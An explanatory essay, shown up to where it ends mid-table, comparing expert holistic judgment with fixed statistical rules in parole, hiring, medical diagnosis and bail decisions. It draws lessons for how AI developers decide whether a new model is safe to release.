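# Expert judgment versus fixed rules in risk decisions, and what the evidence means for releasing AI models

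## Judgment, rules and the decision to release an AI model

Someone making a decision about risk usually has to combine several pieces of evidence into one conclusion. A parole board has a criminal record, prison reports and an interview, while a doctor has test results and a patient's history. They can weigh the evidence in their heads or follow a procedure fixed beforehand, such as a points table. Researchers have compared the accuracy of these two methods since the 1920s, and a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison a lasting subject of research. Companies that build AI models must now likewise decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, either by weighing the evidence as a whole or by applying a rule.

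### One parole file, two methods

When a US federal prisoner asked for parole in the early 1970s, members of the parole board could read his file, talk to him, discuss the case and judge whether he would offend again. The board wanted to make these decisions more structured and more equal. According to *A Comparison of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Criminal History Category* (Maxfield, Harer and colleagues, 2005), it piloted a points score in 1972 and adopted it as its main instrument for decisions in October 1973. Researchers built this "salient factor score" from the records of prisoners who left federal custody in 1970, and checked it on two further groups released that year.

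The U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling policy guidelines* (2013) contain the version that dates from 1998. It has six items and runs from zero to ten, with more points for better prospects. On the first item, a prisoner with no earlier convictions gets three points and a prisoner with four or more gets none. Age also counts, and the Commission explained why in a Federal Register notice (1995) using two imaginary offenders. A man of 50 with three earlier convictions over a 26-year criminal career may be a better risk than a man of 25 with two in six years.

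The 1998 items can be applied to that pair by assuming that every earlier conviction led to more than thirty days in confinement, that both men committed the new offense within three years of their last release, and that neither was on probation or parole at the time.

| Item | Man of 50, three earlier convictions | Man of 25, two earlier convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier convictions | 1 | 1 |
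| Earlier terms of more than thirty days | 0 | 1 |
| Age at the offense, adjusted for earlier terms | 3 | 2 |
| Three years free of confinement before the offense | 0 | 0 |
| Not under supervision or in custody at the time | 1 | 1 |
| Aged 41 or over | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 5 |

Six points put the older man in the "good" group, and five put the younger man in the "fair" group. The official then looks up each man's group and the severity of the offense in a table. For robbery, normally the fifth of eight severity levels, the customary time in custody before release is 36 to 48 months for the older man and 48 to 60 for the younger. A board that only read the two files might have ranked the men the other way round, since the older man has the longer record. It might also have agreed with the table, and its members could have explained why in detail.

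The board members who read the file and form a view are using *holistic judgment*, which means they combine the evidence in their heads to reach an overall conclusion, without a stated procedure. The older literature calls this "clinical" judgment. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) points out that people can and often do give reasons for their holistic judgments, and that a well-argued conclusion is still holistic if its author combined the evidence in the mind. Even a long written justification of such a conclusion lacks a procedure that somebody else could apply to the same evidence and be sure of getting the same answer.

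A *mechanical rule* is a fully specified procedure that always gives the same output for the same inputs. The points table is one. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, a research review by Grove and Meehl (1996), counts any scheme with exactly reproducible results, even a single measurement with a cut-off that somebody may have chosen arbitrarily. A mechanical rule can therefore be a bad rule, but an outsider can check whether it was applied correctly. For example, federal regulations allow a prisoner to appeal on the ground that officials worked out his score incorrectly (eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations).

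*Discretion* is the freedom to reach a conclusion that no rule dictates. It comes in degrees, and the parole system still leaves the Commission a good deal of it. The robber's range is twelve months wide, and the Commission chooses a date within it. The Commission also calls the ranges "merely guidelines" and allows decisions above or below them where circumstances warrant. It lets a "clinical evaluation of risk" override the score itself. For the gravest offenses it sets no upper limit, because those cases vary too much. The U.S. Parole Commission's current regulations still include this table, with its open-ended top category. Most real arrangements also mix rules and discretion, so it helps to ask of each step whether a rule or a person settles it.

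The members of a parole board are *delegates*, people or bodies appointed to make a decision for others or to advise on one. A safety officer at an AI company is also a delegate, and so is an advisory group that the company asks for an opinion.

### Collecting evidence and combining it

In a 1966 review, the psychologist Jack Sawyer distinguished between collecting evidence and combining it. Either step can be done mechanically or by human judgment. A questionnaire with a scoring key collects evidence mechanically, while an interviewer who rates a candidate's drive from one to five collects it by judgment. That rating can then go into a formula like any other number.

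Meijer and colleagues stress that holistic and mechanical methods differ in how they combine information, whatever kind of information it is. Experts are still essential for choosing what information to use, and a rule can include their impressions if someone turns them into numbers. Meijer and colleagues emphasize this because people who dislike rules often believe that a rule excludes the expert.

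A mechanical rule can use highly subjective ratings as inputs. Grove and Meehl describe a scale that Wittman published in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Staff rated thirty items from the patient's social history and a psychiatric examination. Some items were close to plain fact, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were heavily interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character, which few people today would defend as a measurement. The scale was still a mechanical rule because it combined the ratings using a fixed weight for each item.

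A rule can also include an expert's overall impression. In the tutorial by Meijer and colleagues, an employer scores five imaginary candidates from one to five on an ability test, a conscientiousness scale, a questionnaire about their past and a structured interview. With equal weights, the fourth candidate totals 13.5 and the second 13. The employer then rates each candidate's overall suitability, giving the fourth 2 and the second 3.5, and adds this rating as a fifth score. The totals become 15.5 and 16.5, which puts the second candidate ahead. The employer's general impression has changed the ranking, but a fixed formula still determines it once the ratings are in. Meijer and colleagues call this mechanical synthesis. In what they call holistic synthesis, the employer uses the same information but computes the total first and may then change it in light of everything else, so the final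 decision depends on the employer's judgment rather than the formula.

*Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions*, a paper on recruitment, distinguishes a global rating of an applicant from separate ratings of specific aspects. A rule whose single input was an expert's global rating would be mechanical only in name, because the expert would have combined the information before the rule was applied. How mechanical a procedure is therefore depends on how much of the information has already been combined in its inputs.

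Sawyer's distinction shows why one common argument for discretion fails. It may well be true that only an experienced person can notice a certain warning sign, and that is a reason to have experienced people look for the sign and record it. But it does not settle whether they should also weigh the sign against everything else. The harder case is an observation that the rule does not cover.

### Predicting harm and deciding what is acceptable

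A risk decision requires both a prediction of how likely harm is and a judgment about whether that likelihood is acceptable given the potential benefits. In the parole system, the salient factor score provides the prediction, while the table of months reflects a judgment about how long prisoners should serve. Data on reoffending alone could not show that a robber with a "fair" prognosis should serve at least 48 months rather than 36, because the answer also depends on how much weight people give to punishment, public safety and a year of the man's life.

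A single measure can have two purposes that conflict. When the US Sentencing Commission built its own measure of criminal history in the 1980s, it borrowed heavily from the parole score, but it wanted the measure to reflect how blameworthy an offender was as well as how likely he was to offend again. Maxfield and colleagues report that the commission's members knew age predicts reoffending but left it out on policy grounds. That omission would be a defect in a pure forecast, but not necessarily in a measure that was also meant to reflect blame.

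Let *p* be the probability that a release causes harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the benefit of release. If the decision rests only on comparing expected harm with benefit, release is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is smaller than *B*, that is, when *p* is below *B*/*H*. For a benefit of 1, that limit is one percent if the possible harm is 100 and a tenth of a percent if it is 1,000. Two people can agree on *p* and still disagree about release because they value the harm or the benefit differently. They can also agree on release with quite different estimates of *p*.

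A rule may determine the prediction, the decision, both or neither. If the Commission had to follow the score and the table without exception, and the table gave a single date, rules would determine both. If board members saw the score and then did whatever they thought right, a rule would supply the prediction and people would make the decision. In a less familiar but workable arrangement, experts estimate the probability of harm by judgment, and a policy fixes in advance the probability above which release is refused. A board that reads the file and forms a view uses no rule for either the prediction or the decision.

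Separating prediction from decision matters for any claim about accuracy, because only the prediction can be checked against what later happened, at least over many cases. A decision can still be judged by whether it followed from a good prediction and from values that its makers were prepared to state, but calling a refusal of parole "inaccurate" usually means that the forecast behind it was wrong.

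### What a release decision involves

A *release decision* is the decision to make an AI model available outside the company that developed it, with or without restrictions. The details differ between companies, but the basic process is fairly simple. Staff test the new model for dangerous abilities, such as giving substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A written policy sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. These may include limits on who can use the model, software that screens requests and answers, and protection against theft of the model. Designated people then review the results and decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or delay its release.

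Some of this work can be mechanical and some of it is hard to imagine without judgment.

| Step | What a mechanical rule can settle | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | The score on a fixed set of tasks | Which dangers to test for, and how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities |
| Comparing with the threshold | Whether the score passes a stated cut-off | Whether the results together amount to the ability that the policy describes |
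| Checking the safeguards | Whether each required measure is in place, and what share of test attacks it stops | Whether the measures would hold against attacks that nobody has tried |
| Concluding | Release if, and only if, the earlier steps come out as specified | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

The middle column depends on judgment more than it appears to. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, has kept a public log of its release policy since 2023. In October 2024 it reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as giving it several attempts and keeping the best. A model that fails a task once may succeed in one of ten attempts, so the number of attempts can determine which side of a cut-off it falls on. Anthropic believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low, which was a judgment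 it could not have taken from the cut-off.

The threshold can have a similar problem. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that a new model had not reached a threshold for the ability to do AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A policy may thus be written as a rule that requires a certain action if the model reaches a certain level, while people use holistic judgment to decide whether it has reached that level. Whether they need such judgment depends on how the threshold is worded and on what the tests can measure.

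### The question of accuracy

Is a delegate's overall judgment of such a risk more or less accurate than a fixed rule, and under what conditions? In the first known comparison of the two, which Grove and Meehl trace to 1928, the answer depended on which outcome was being predicted. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied what became of 3,000 parolees from three prisons in Illinois. For each man he took 21 facts, such as the type of offense and the number of earlier ones, and counted those that experts considered favorable or unfavorable. Three prison psychiatrists, who had access to the same facts, made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. They were also undecided about a sizable fraction of the men, whereas the count gave a forecast for every one.

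Grove and Meehl conclude that even this crude count was superior. Someone who cared only about identifying the men who would succeed could have drawn a slightly different conclusion from the same figures. The two kinds of error are also very unequal for AI models, since releasing a model that does grave harm is much worse than holding back one that would have done none. An expert who declines to give a verdict still affects the outcome, because the company must do something with the model in the meantime.

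Burgess could look up what happened to 3,000 paroled men. An AI company releases a small number of models, each different from the last, and if it holds one back, nobody finds out what that model would have done. Most of the evidence comparing expert judgment with fixed rules therefore comes from parole, medicine, hiring and similar fields. How much it applies to AI depends on how closely judging a model resembles judging a prisoner, a patient or a job applicant.

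## What comparisons of experts and formulas found

In the early 1940s, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin ran a comparison similar to Burgess's parole study, but with college students. Guidance counselors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them, and could consult their school records and their scores on tests of ability, interests and personality. Sarbin compared these predictions with those of a formula that, according to Grove and Meehl, used only a student's high school rank and score on an aptitude test.

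*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 research review by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, gives the results as correlations. A correlation of 0 means the predictions had no relation to the grades, and 1 means they tracked the grades perfectly. In a group of 89 students, the counselors reached 0.69 and the formula 0.70. In a group of 73, the counselors reached 0.35 and the formula 0.45. The review lists the counselors' wider set of information as inputs to the formula too, so the two accounts differ on how simple the formula was. Whichever is right, the counselors had met the students and still did not beat the formula.

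Paul Meehl's 1954 book gathered about twenty comparisons of experts with statistical methods, depending on how one classifies a few borderline studies. Grove and Meehl report that the statistical method equaled or beat the experts in every one, even though many of the formulas were far from the best that the data allowed. In a new preface four decades later, Meehl wrote that subsequent studies had "tended overwhelmingly to come out in the same way" (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*).

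Twenty studies is a small sample, though, and counting wins doesn't show how large they were. A formula that predicted correctly for just one more student in a thousand than a counselor did would count as a win, but the gain would be too small to justify changing how a college admits students.

### 136 studies on one scale

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues measured the gap using 136 studies in which people and mechanical rules had predicted the same thing. They included only studies of human behavior or health, such as a diagnosis, a patient's recovery or success in a job, and left out subjects like the weather.

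The studies measured accuracy in different ways, some as the percentage of correct predictions and others as a correlation. Grove and colleagues therefore converted each figure to a common scale and subtracted the experts' accuracy from the rule's. They counted a study as clearly favoring one side only if the difference reached a minimum size.

By that standard, 63 studies favored the rule, 65 showed roughly equal accuracy, and 8 favored the experts. The average advantage of the rules was about 10 percent. Depending on the method of analysis, the rule had a substantial lead in 33 to 47 percent of the studies. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) points out that the distribution was also lopsided, because when the rules were better, they were more often far better.

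The rule did at least about as well as the experts in 128 of the 136 studies. People sometimes summarize this as "formulas beat experts", which is too strong, because in more than half of the studies the rule did not beat the experts or beat them only slightly. When the two tie, a hospital that sees thousands of patients may still prefer the rule because it costs less than a specialist's time. A company that decides a few times a year whether to release an AI model would save little that way, so a tie gives it little reason to prefer either.

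Grove and colleagues also looked for conditions that changed the result. More experienced experts did no better against the rules than less experienced ones. The rules outperformed experts by more when the evidence included a clinical interview, although many professionals believe their skill matters most in that part of an assessment.

The eight exceptions came from no single field. In seven of them, the experts had more data than the rule. Grove and Meehl thought the simplest explanation was a combination of this extra information and chance, since a collection of 136 studies will contain some lucky results. Extra information may help experts in some cases, but not reliably, because Sarbin's counselors had plenty of it and interviews were associated with worse results in the other studies.

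### Patients, job applicants and students

Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues (2006), in *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project*, studied predictions by mental health practitioners, using 67 studies from a 56-year period. In the most stringent set, which had 48 comparisons, statistical methods raised accuracy by 13 percent. If that is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, a formula would be right 56 or 57 times in a hundred where a practitioner is right 50 times. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, 52 percent of the 48 comparisons favored the statistical method, 38 percent found the two comparable, and 10 percent favored the practitioners.

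These proportions are close to those of Grove and colleagues. Both reviews cover much the same decades and probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be. Ægisdóttir and colleagues also found that the gap varied with what people were predicting, where the data came from, what type of formula the researchers used and how much information the experts and formulas each had. The 13 percent average is therefore a poor guide to any particular task.

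Kuncel and colleagues compared experts with formulas in hiring and college admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. To be fair to the experts, they made sure the formula never used information that the experts lacked, and in many cases the experts had more. The experts also knew the jobs and organizations. The table shows the average correlation between each method's predictions and what the workers or students later achieved.

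| What the method predicted | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 50 percent higher than the experts'. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer who hires three applicants in ten could lose a quarter of the extra good hires its selection system produces by letting people combine the information in their heads. Both methods are still weak predictors. The formula accounts for about 19 percent of the differences in performance between workers, and the experts' predictions account for about 8 percent, as calculated by squaring the correlations.

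Some of these formulas had an advantage that would disappear in practice. A *fitted rule* is a mechanical rule whose weights or cut-offs come from past cases with known outcomes. If researchers choose the weights that best match 35 employees and then test the formula on the same 35, it will look more accurate than it is, because the weights also match chance patterns in that group. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this statistically. The figures in the table assume that an organization keeps refining its weights as data accumulate. When they applied a stricter correction, which assumes the formula is fitted once and then used on new people, its lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not outperform it.

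In eight of the 25 samples, researchers gave every input the same weight instead of fitting the weights to the group. The formula still outperformed the experts in all eight, by between 0.07 and 0.17, which is surprising for such a crude method. Overfitting therefore cannot explain the whole difference. The experts did better in only one of the 25 samples, which covered 38 students. The faculty's ratings reached 0.74 in that sample, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

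### Diagnosis, where doctors hold their own

The results look different in medicine when doctors and rules diagnose the same patients at about the same time. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covered 31 studies that made this comparison for 13 conditions, including broken ankles, appendicitis and blood clots in the lung. The rules came from statistical analysis of earlier patients, and the review included only rules that had been tested on patients other than those used to build them.

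For each comparison, Sanders and colleagues recorded how many people each method cleared and how many of those people had the disease. The total matters because healthy people who are not cleared may go through further tests or treatment unnecessarily. Forty-one of the comparisons were between a rule and a doctor's judgment alone.

| Missed diagnoses: rule compared with doctor | False alarms: rule compared with doctor | Number of comparisons |
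|---|---|---|
| Fewer | More | 2 |
| Similar | Fewer | 7 |
| Similar | Similar | 16 |
| Similar | More | 10 |
| More | Fewer | 2 |
| More | Similar | 3 |
| More | More | 1 |

The figure of ten comes from subtraction, using the totals that Sanders and colleagues give. The rule was not better on both counts in any comparison. It was better on one and level on the other in seven. The doctors were ahead in fourteen, a total reached by adding up the rows where the rule was worse on at least one count and better on neither. In the remaining twenty, either the two methods were level or the rule made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

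This does not establish that doctors are better. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two of the four points they checked. Some flaws favored the rules. Researchers often applied a rule to old records, and it was unclear whether they already knew who had turned out to be ill. Other flaws favored the doctors. In the ankle studies, doctors had to say who needed an X-ray, but some knew that every patient would get one anyway, so they could clear more patients than they would have in ordinary practice. The doctors seemed much more efficient than the rule in two of the three ankle studies. Yet in a randomized trial in French hospitals, where the choice had consequences, doctors ordered X-rays for 99.6 percent of patients, while the same rule led to X-rays for 79 percent.

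Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found a similar result in a more recent review of 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models in predicting patients' outcomes. They looked at *discrimination*, which is how well a method ranks patients from low to high risk. A common measure is the probability that a patient who later has the bad outcome was given a higher risk estimate than one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The median score was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors.

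Colunga-Lozano and colleagues also looked at *calibration*, or whether the stated probabilities match what happens. If a doctor gives a hundred patients a 20 percent risk, about twenty of them should have the outcome. The models did better on this measure, although only four studies made the comparison directly and 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias. Calibration matters a great deal when a decision depends on whether a risk is above a fixed limit, because a doctor can rank every patient correctly and still put all of them on the wrong side of the limit.

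### Did the early studies treat experts unfairly?

The psychologist Robert Holt (1958), in *Clinical and Statistical Prediction*, argued that Meehl's comparisons were unfair to the experts. In his view, researchers had often asked clinicians to predict outcomes they knew little about from data someone else had chosen, while the formula's builders had studied how the data related to the outcome. Holt thought clinicians should have the same chance to study the outcome and choose their evidence before anyone compared them with a formula.

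The later evidence answers part of this. The experts in the hiring studies knew the jobs and often had more information than the formula, but they still did worse in 24 of 25 samples. Experience also did not narrow the gap in the studies that Grove and colleagues collected, as it should have if unfamiliarity with the task had been the experts' main handicap.

The medical studies give Holt some support, however. The doctors were seeing patients as part of their normal work, and they were about as accurate as the rules. Many of them recorded their findings on a structured form before giving an opinion, which Sanders and colleagues think may have improved their accuracy. A fair test of holistic judgment probably does need people who are familiar with the kind of outcome they are predicting and have collected their evidence carefully. It is less clear that such people would beat a rule, since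 the doctors seldom beat the rules on both types of error.

### The quality of the studies

Another objection is that many of the studies are old or of poor quality. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined this in 2021 for predictions of violence and other offending. They looked at nine earlier reviews that, by their manuscript's count, drew on 46 primary studies. The reviews had concluded that structured assessments were superior, but none of the reviews had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgments. Two thirds of the primary studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89 percent had serious weaknesses in method.

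Many of those studies used a legal or administrative decision in place of an expert's prediction, treating a court's decision to detain someone, for example, as a forecast that he would offend. A court may detain a person for other reasons, such as the gravity of the charge, so counting its decision as a failed forecast if he does not offend makes human judgment look worse than it is.

The same research group then compared risk assessment tools directly with unstructured judgments in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025). They registered their plan in advance so that they could not adjust the analysis to fit the results. They found 31 studies with 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did. This advantage held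 across populations and settings, and after the researchers accounted for weaknesses in the studies. So the objection to the older evidence on offending was valid, but better evidence led to the same conclusion.

That conclusion does not extend to medicine, where reviewers who also compared the two methods directly found little difference. No review fully explains why the results differ by field. One possible reason is that doctors can learn from experience sooner. A doctor often finds out within days whether a patient had a blood clot, while a parole officer may wait years to find out whether a prediction was right.

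### When one error is worse than the other

A method can be more accurate overall and still be the worse choice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a dangerous disease. A cautious doctor sends 300 patients for further tests, including 48 of the 50 who are ill. She misses two ill patients and raises 252 false alarms, so she is right about 746 patients. Under a rule, only 100 patients are sent for tests, including 40 who are ill. This results in ten missed cases and 60 false alarms, so the rule is right about 930 patients.

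The rule is right about 93 percent of patients and the doctor about 75 percent. The rule gives 192 fewer false alarms but misses eight more sick people, so the doctor's approach is better if missing one sick person is more than 24 times as bad as a false alarm. The rule would look much better than the doctor in a study that reported only the percentage of correct predictions.

Much of the evidence for rules has this weakness, because overall accuracy treats the two errors alike. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* argues that experts repeatedly do worse than rules because performance is judged by averages. An average can hide a few very harmful mistakes among many low-stakes successes, so anyone who worries about rare disasters should want to know which cases the method got wrong.

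Defenders of rules can fairly reply that the doctor in the example is more cautious than the rule, and that lowering the rule's cut-off would make it more cautious too. If the rule sent 300 patients for tests, it might find 49 of the 50. To learn which method predicts better, one has to compare them at the same level of caution, for example by having each send the same number of patients for tests. Sanders and colleagues suspect that different cut-offs explain most of the trade-offs they found. They also note that a doctor's cut-off is unstated and may shift from one patient to the next.

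The unequal harm from the two errors in releasing an AI model is therefore a reason to set a strict limit. It does not by itself favor a committee or a rule, because either can be cautious enough to hold a model back. The better method is the one that more accurately identifies which models to hold back at a given level of caution.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

All these comparisons depend on knowing what happened afterward, but the decision itself often determines whether anyone can find out. A judge who sets bail can learn whether a released defendant came back to court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case.

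Suppose a hundred defendants have identical records, and a judge jails the twenty who seem likely to flee. Of the eighty she releases, eight (ten percent) fail to return. A formula built from the records of those eighty would estimate a ten percent risk for all hundred and recommend releasing the other twenty as well. If half of those twenty would have fled, releasing everyone would lead to 18 failures rather than the ten the formula predicts. The data can't show that the judge was right to jail those who would have fled, because jailing them prevented it.

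Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around this, using several hundred thousand bail cases from New York City. The courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar groups of defendants, but some judges released many more people than others. The researchers started with the people released by the most lenient judges, whose outcomes were all known. They then used an algorithm to select which of these people to jail, starting with those it rated riskiest, until the release rate matched a stricter judge's.

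This works because outcomes are missing only for defendants who were jailed. If the algorithm would jail someone a lenient judge released, the researchers can see from the records whether that person failed to return to court, and so what jail would have prevented. They never have to guess what someone jailed by the lenient judges would have done. They can then compare the algorithm's choices with those of stricter judges at the same release rate, so that differences in caution don't distort the result. The algorithm did better. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants it placed in the riskiest one percent, and more than half of those released failed to return to court.

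In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that the algorithm could cut failures to return by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 percent with no rise in failures. These larger figures are less certain than the comparison with lenient judges, because the simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed and has to estimate what they would have done. The gains remained when the researchers allowed for hidden differences between jailed and released defendants. Judges might also have been pursuing other aims, such as preventing violent crime or avoiding racial disparities, but in the simulations the algorithm could improve on those outcomes too.

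The older comparisons have the same problem in a milder form. An employer sees the performance only of the people it hired, and a college sees the grades only of those it admitted. Kuncel and colleagues note that this makes both methods look weaker than they are, because the people selected are more alike than the applicants were, but the researchers lacked the data to correct for it.

The approach with lenient judges would be hard to repeat for AI models because it needs many similar cases and several people who decide them with different degrees of caution. If one company releases a model and another holds back a different one, the first model's record is weak evidence of what the second would have done.

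### How far the evidence reaches

Grove and colleagues left out nonhuman outcomes, so their average is not direct evidence about judging a machine. Their evidence still has some relevance, because harm from an AI model depends partly on what people do with it. But none of their 136 studies asked an expert to assess a new technology.

Every study also needed a known outcome, and usually dozens or hundreds of comparable cases. That excludes the risks for which people most want expert judgment, such as a disaster that has never occurred. The lack of studies of these risks is not evidence that experts predict them well or that a rule would do better.

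Some people defend holistic judgment by arguing that an expert can adapt when circumstances change, whereas a formula may go out of date. Kuncel and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence for this in hiring, and that the main components of a manager's job have stayed much the same for decades. They add that a formula keeps most of its accuracy unless an input that used to be a good sign becomes a bad one. This answer is reasonable for managers but less reassuring for AI models, because a test that was hard for one model can be easy for its successor and may then reveal little about the remaining dangers.

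A company can check some of the smaller predictions within a release decision. For example, staff can forecast how many of a thousand test attacks will get past a safeguard, or whether a model will complete a certain task when given more attempts, and then run the test. The company could record forecasts from both its experts and a simple formula before each test, then compare their accuracy. It could consider the results alongside the evidence from courts and hospitals.

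## Why simple formulas match or beat expert judgment

Sarbin's counselors may have failed to beat the formula because they gave the interview too much weight, or because they treated similar students differently from one day to the next. The grades may also have depended largely on things nobody could have known in advance. Since the 1960s, psychologists have separated these explanations using the *lens model*, which comes from the work of Egon Brunswik.

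### The lens model

The lens model describes a judge who uses *cues* to predict an *outcome*. In Sarbin's study, the judge is a counselor, the outcome is a student's grades, and the cues include the student's school rank and test scores.

Researchers fit two linear formulas to the same cues. Each multiplies every cue by a fixed weight and adds up the results. One predicts the outcomes as closely as possible, and the other does the same for the judge's answers. If grades depend twice as much on school rank as on test scores, but the counselor treats the two as equally important, the weights in the two formulas will differ. If the second formula predicts her answers only roughly, she must be doing something besides applying those weights.

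The judge's accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between her predictions and the outcomes. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, use an equation from 1964 that splits this accuracy into parts:

*r* = *G* · *Re* · *Rs* + *C* · √(1 − *Re*²) · √(1 − *Rs*²)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| *Re* | How well the best linear formula predicts the outcome from the cues |
| *Rs* | How well a linear formula predicts the judge's own answers from the cues |
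| *G* | How closely the predictions of these two formulas agree |
| *C* | How closely the errors of these two formulas agree |

All four terms are correlations. *Re* describes the task, since even the best formula will predict poorly if the cues are only weakly related to the outcome. *G* is high when the judge weighs the cues much as the best formula does. Researchers usually read *Rs* as the judge's consistency, although it will also be low for a judge who consistently applies a method that a linear formula cannot represent.

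*C* is the least obvious term. Suppose the counselor predicts higher grades for some students than her usual weights would give, and those students then do better than the best formula predicted. She must be using something valid that both formulas miss. It may be a fact that nobody recorded as a cue, or a pattern that a weighted sum of cues cannot capture.

Suppose *G* is 0.9, *Re* is 0.7 and *Rs* is 0.8. If the judge has no knowledge beyond the formulas, *C* is 0 and her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50. A formula that always applied her weights would have an *Rs* of 1 and an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The best linear formula would reach 0.70. The judge therefore loses 0.13 because she is inconsistent and 0.07 because her weights are not the best ones.

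If *C* is 0.3, the second half of the equation adds 0.3 × 0.71 × 0.6, or about 0.13, which brings the judge up to 0.63. Her extra knowledge makes up for her inconsistency, so she matches the formula that imitates her. To match the best formula, she would need a *C* of about 0.46.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

*Judgmental bootstrapping* means replacing a judge with a linear formula that imitates the judge. An analyst might ask an expert to assess a hundred cases, find the weights that best reproduce the expert's answers, and apply those weights to new cases. The analyst doesn't need to know how any of the cases turned out.

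A formula whose weights all come from an expert's judgments can be more accurate than the expert because it applies the expert's usual weights the same way every time. A tired or distracted expert may judge the same case differently on different days. But the formula also leaves out any valid knowledge that its weights do not capture, so it improves on the expert only if the inconsistency caused more error than the lost knowledge would have prevented.

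Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists and 861 psychiatric patients. The psychologists saw each patient's eleven scores on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Many clinicians believed this diagnosis depended on the pattern among the scores. If they were right, a formula that only adds up the scores should have been at a disadvantage.

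The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, and the formulas that imitated them averaged 0.31. Of these formulas, 86 percent were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built each formula from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate than the psychologist 72 percent of the time. His average figures for *G*, *Re*, *Rs* and *C* were 0.68, 0.46, 0.77 and 0.08. With these values, the equation gives about 0.29 for a psychologist and 0.31 for the imitation, close to what he observed.

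Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient. This average reached 0.35, better than the typical formula imitating a single psychologist, because many individual errors canceled out. A formula that imitated the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. A group can therefore gain some of the benefit of consistency without a formula, but every member has to judge every case.

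Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that bootstrapping improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He recommended it particularly where outcome data are missing or vague. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, cites three studies in which bootstrapping improved companies' production decisions.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgment tasks in 78 works. On average, the judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual outcomes, compared with 0.64 for the formulas that imitated them. Most of these judges were novices, however. In the 27 tasks with experts, the correlations were 0.49 for the judges and 0.51 for their imitations, and Karelaia and Hogarth put the average gain at only 0.01. *C*, which measures what judges know beyond the formula, averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03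 for novices, so the experts' extra knowledge nearly made up for their inconsistency.

The best linear formula averaged 0.74 in the expert tasks. Most of the gap between experts and the best formula therefore came from the experts' weights rather than their inconsistency. Overfitting probably makes that gap look larger than it is. The averages are also somewhat uncertain. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* criticizes earlier reviews for not properly correcting for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. The journal version of Karelaia and Hogarth's review, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 tasks, so its figures may differ slightly.

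### Equal weights and random weights

If imitating a judge improves accuracy, the judge's weights might contain real expertise. Dawes (1979) tested this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* by comparing them with weights that contained almost none. He and Bernard Corrigan put all the cues on a common scale and made each count in the right direction, so that a higher test score, for instance, always raised the predicted grade. They then chose the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each task. They also tried equal weights.

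Dawes called formulas like these *improper linear models*, because their weights were not fitted to the outcomes. The table shows the average correlation with the outcome in five tasks. The last column is for weights fitted to some cases and tested on others.

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's patients) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
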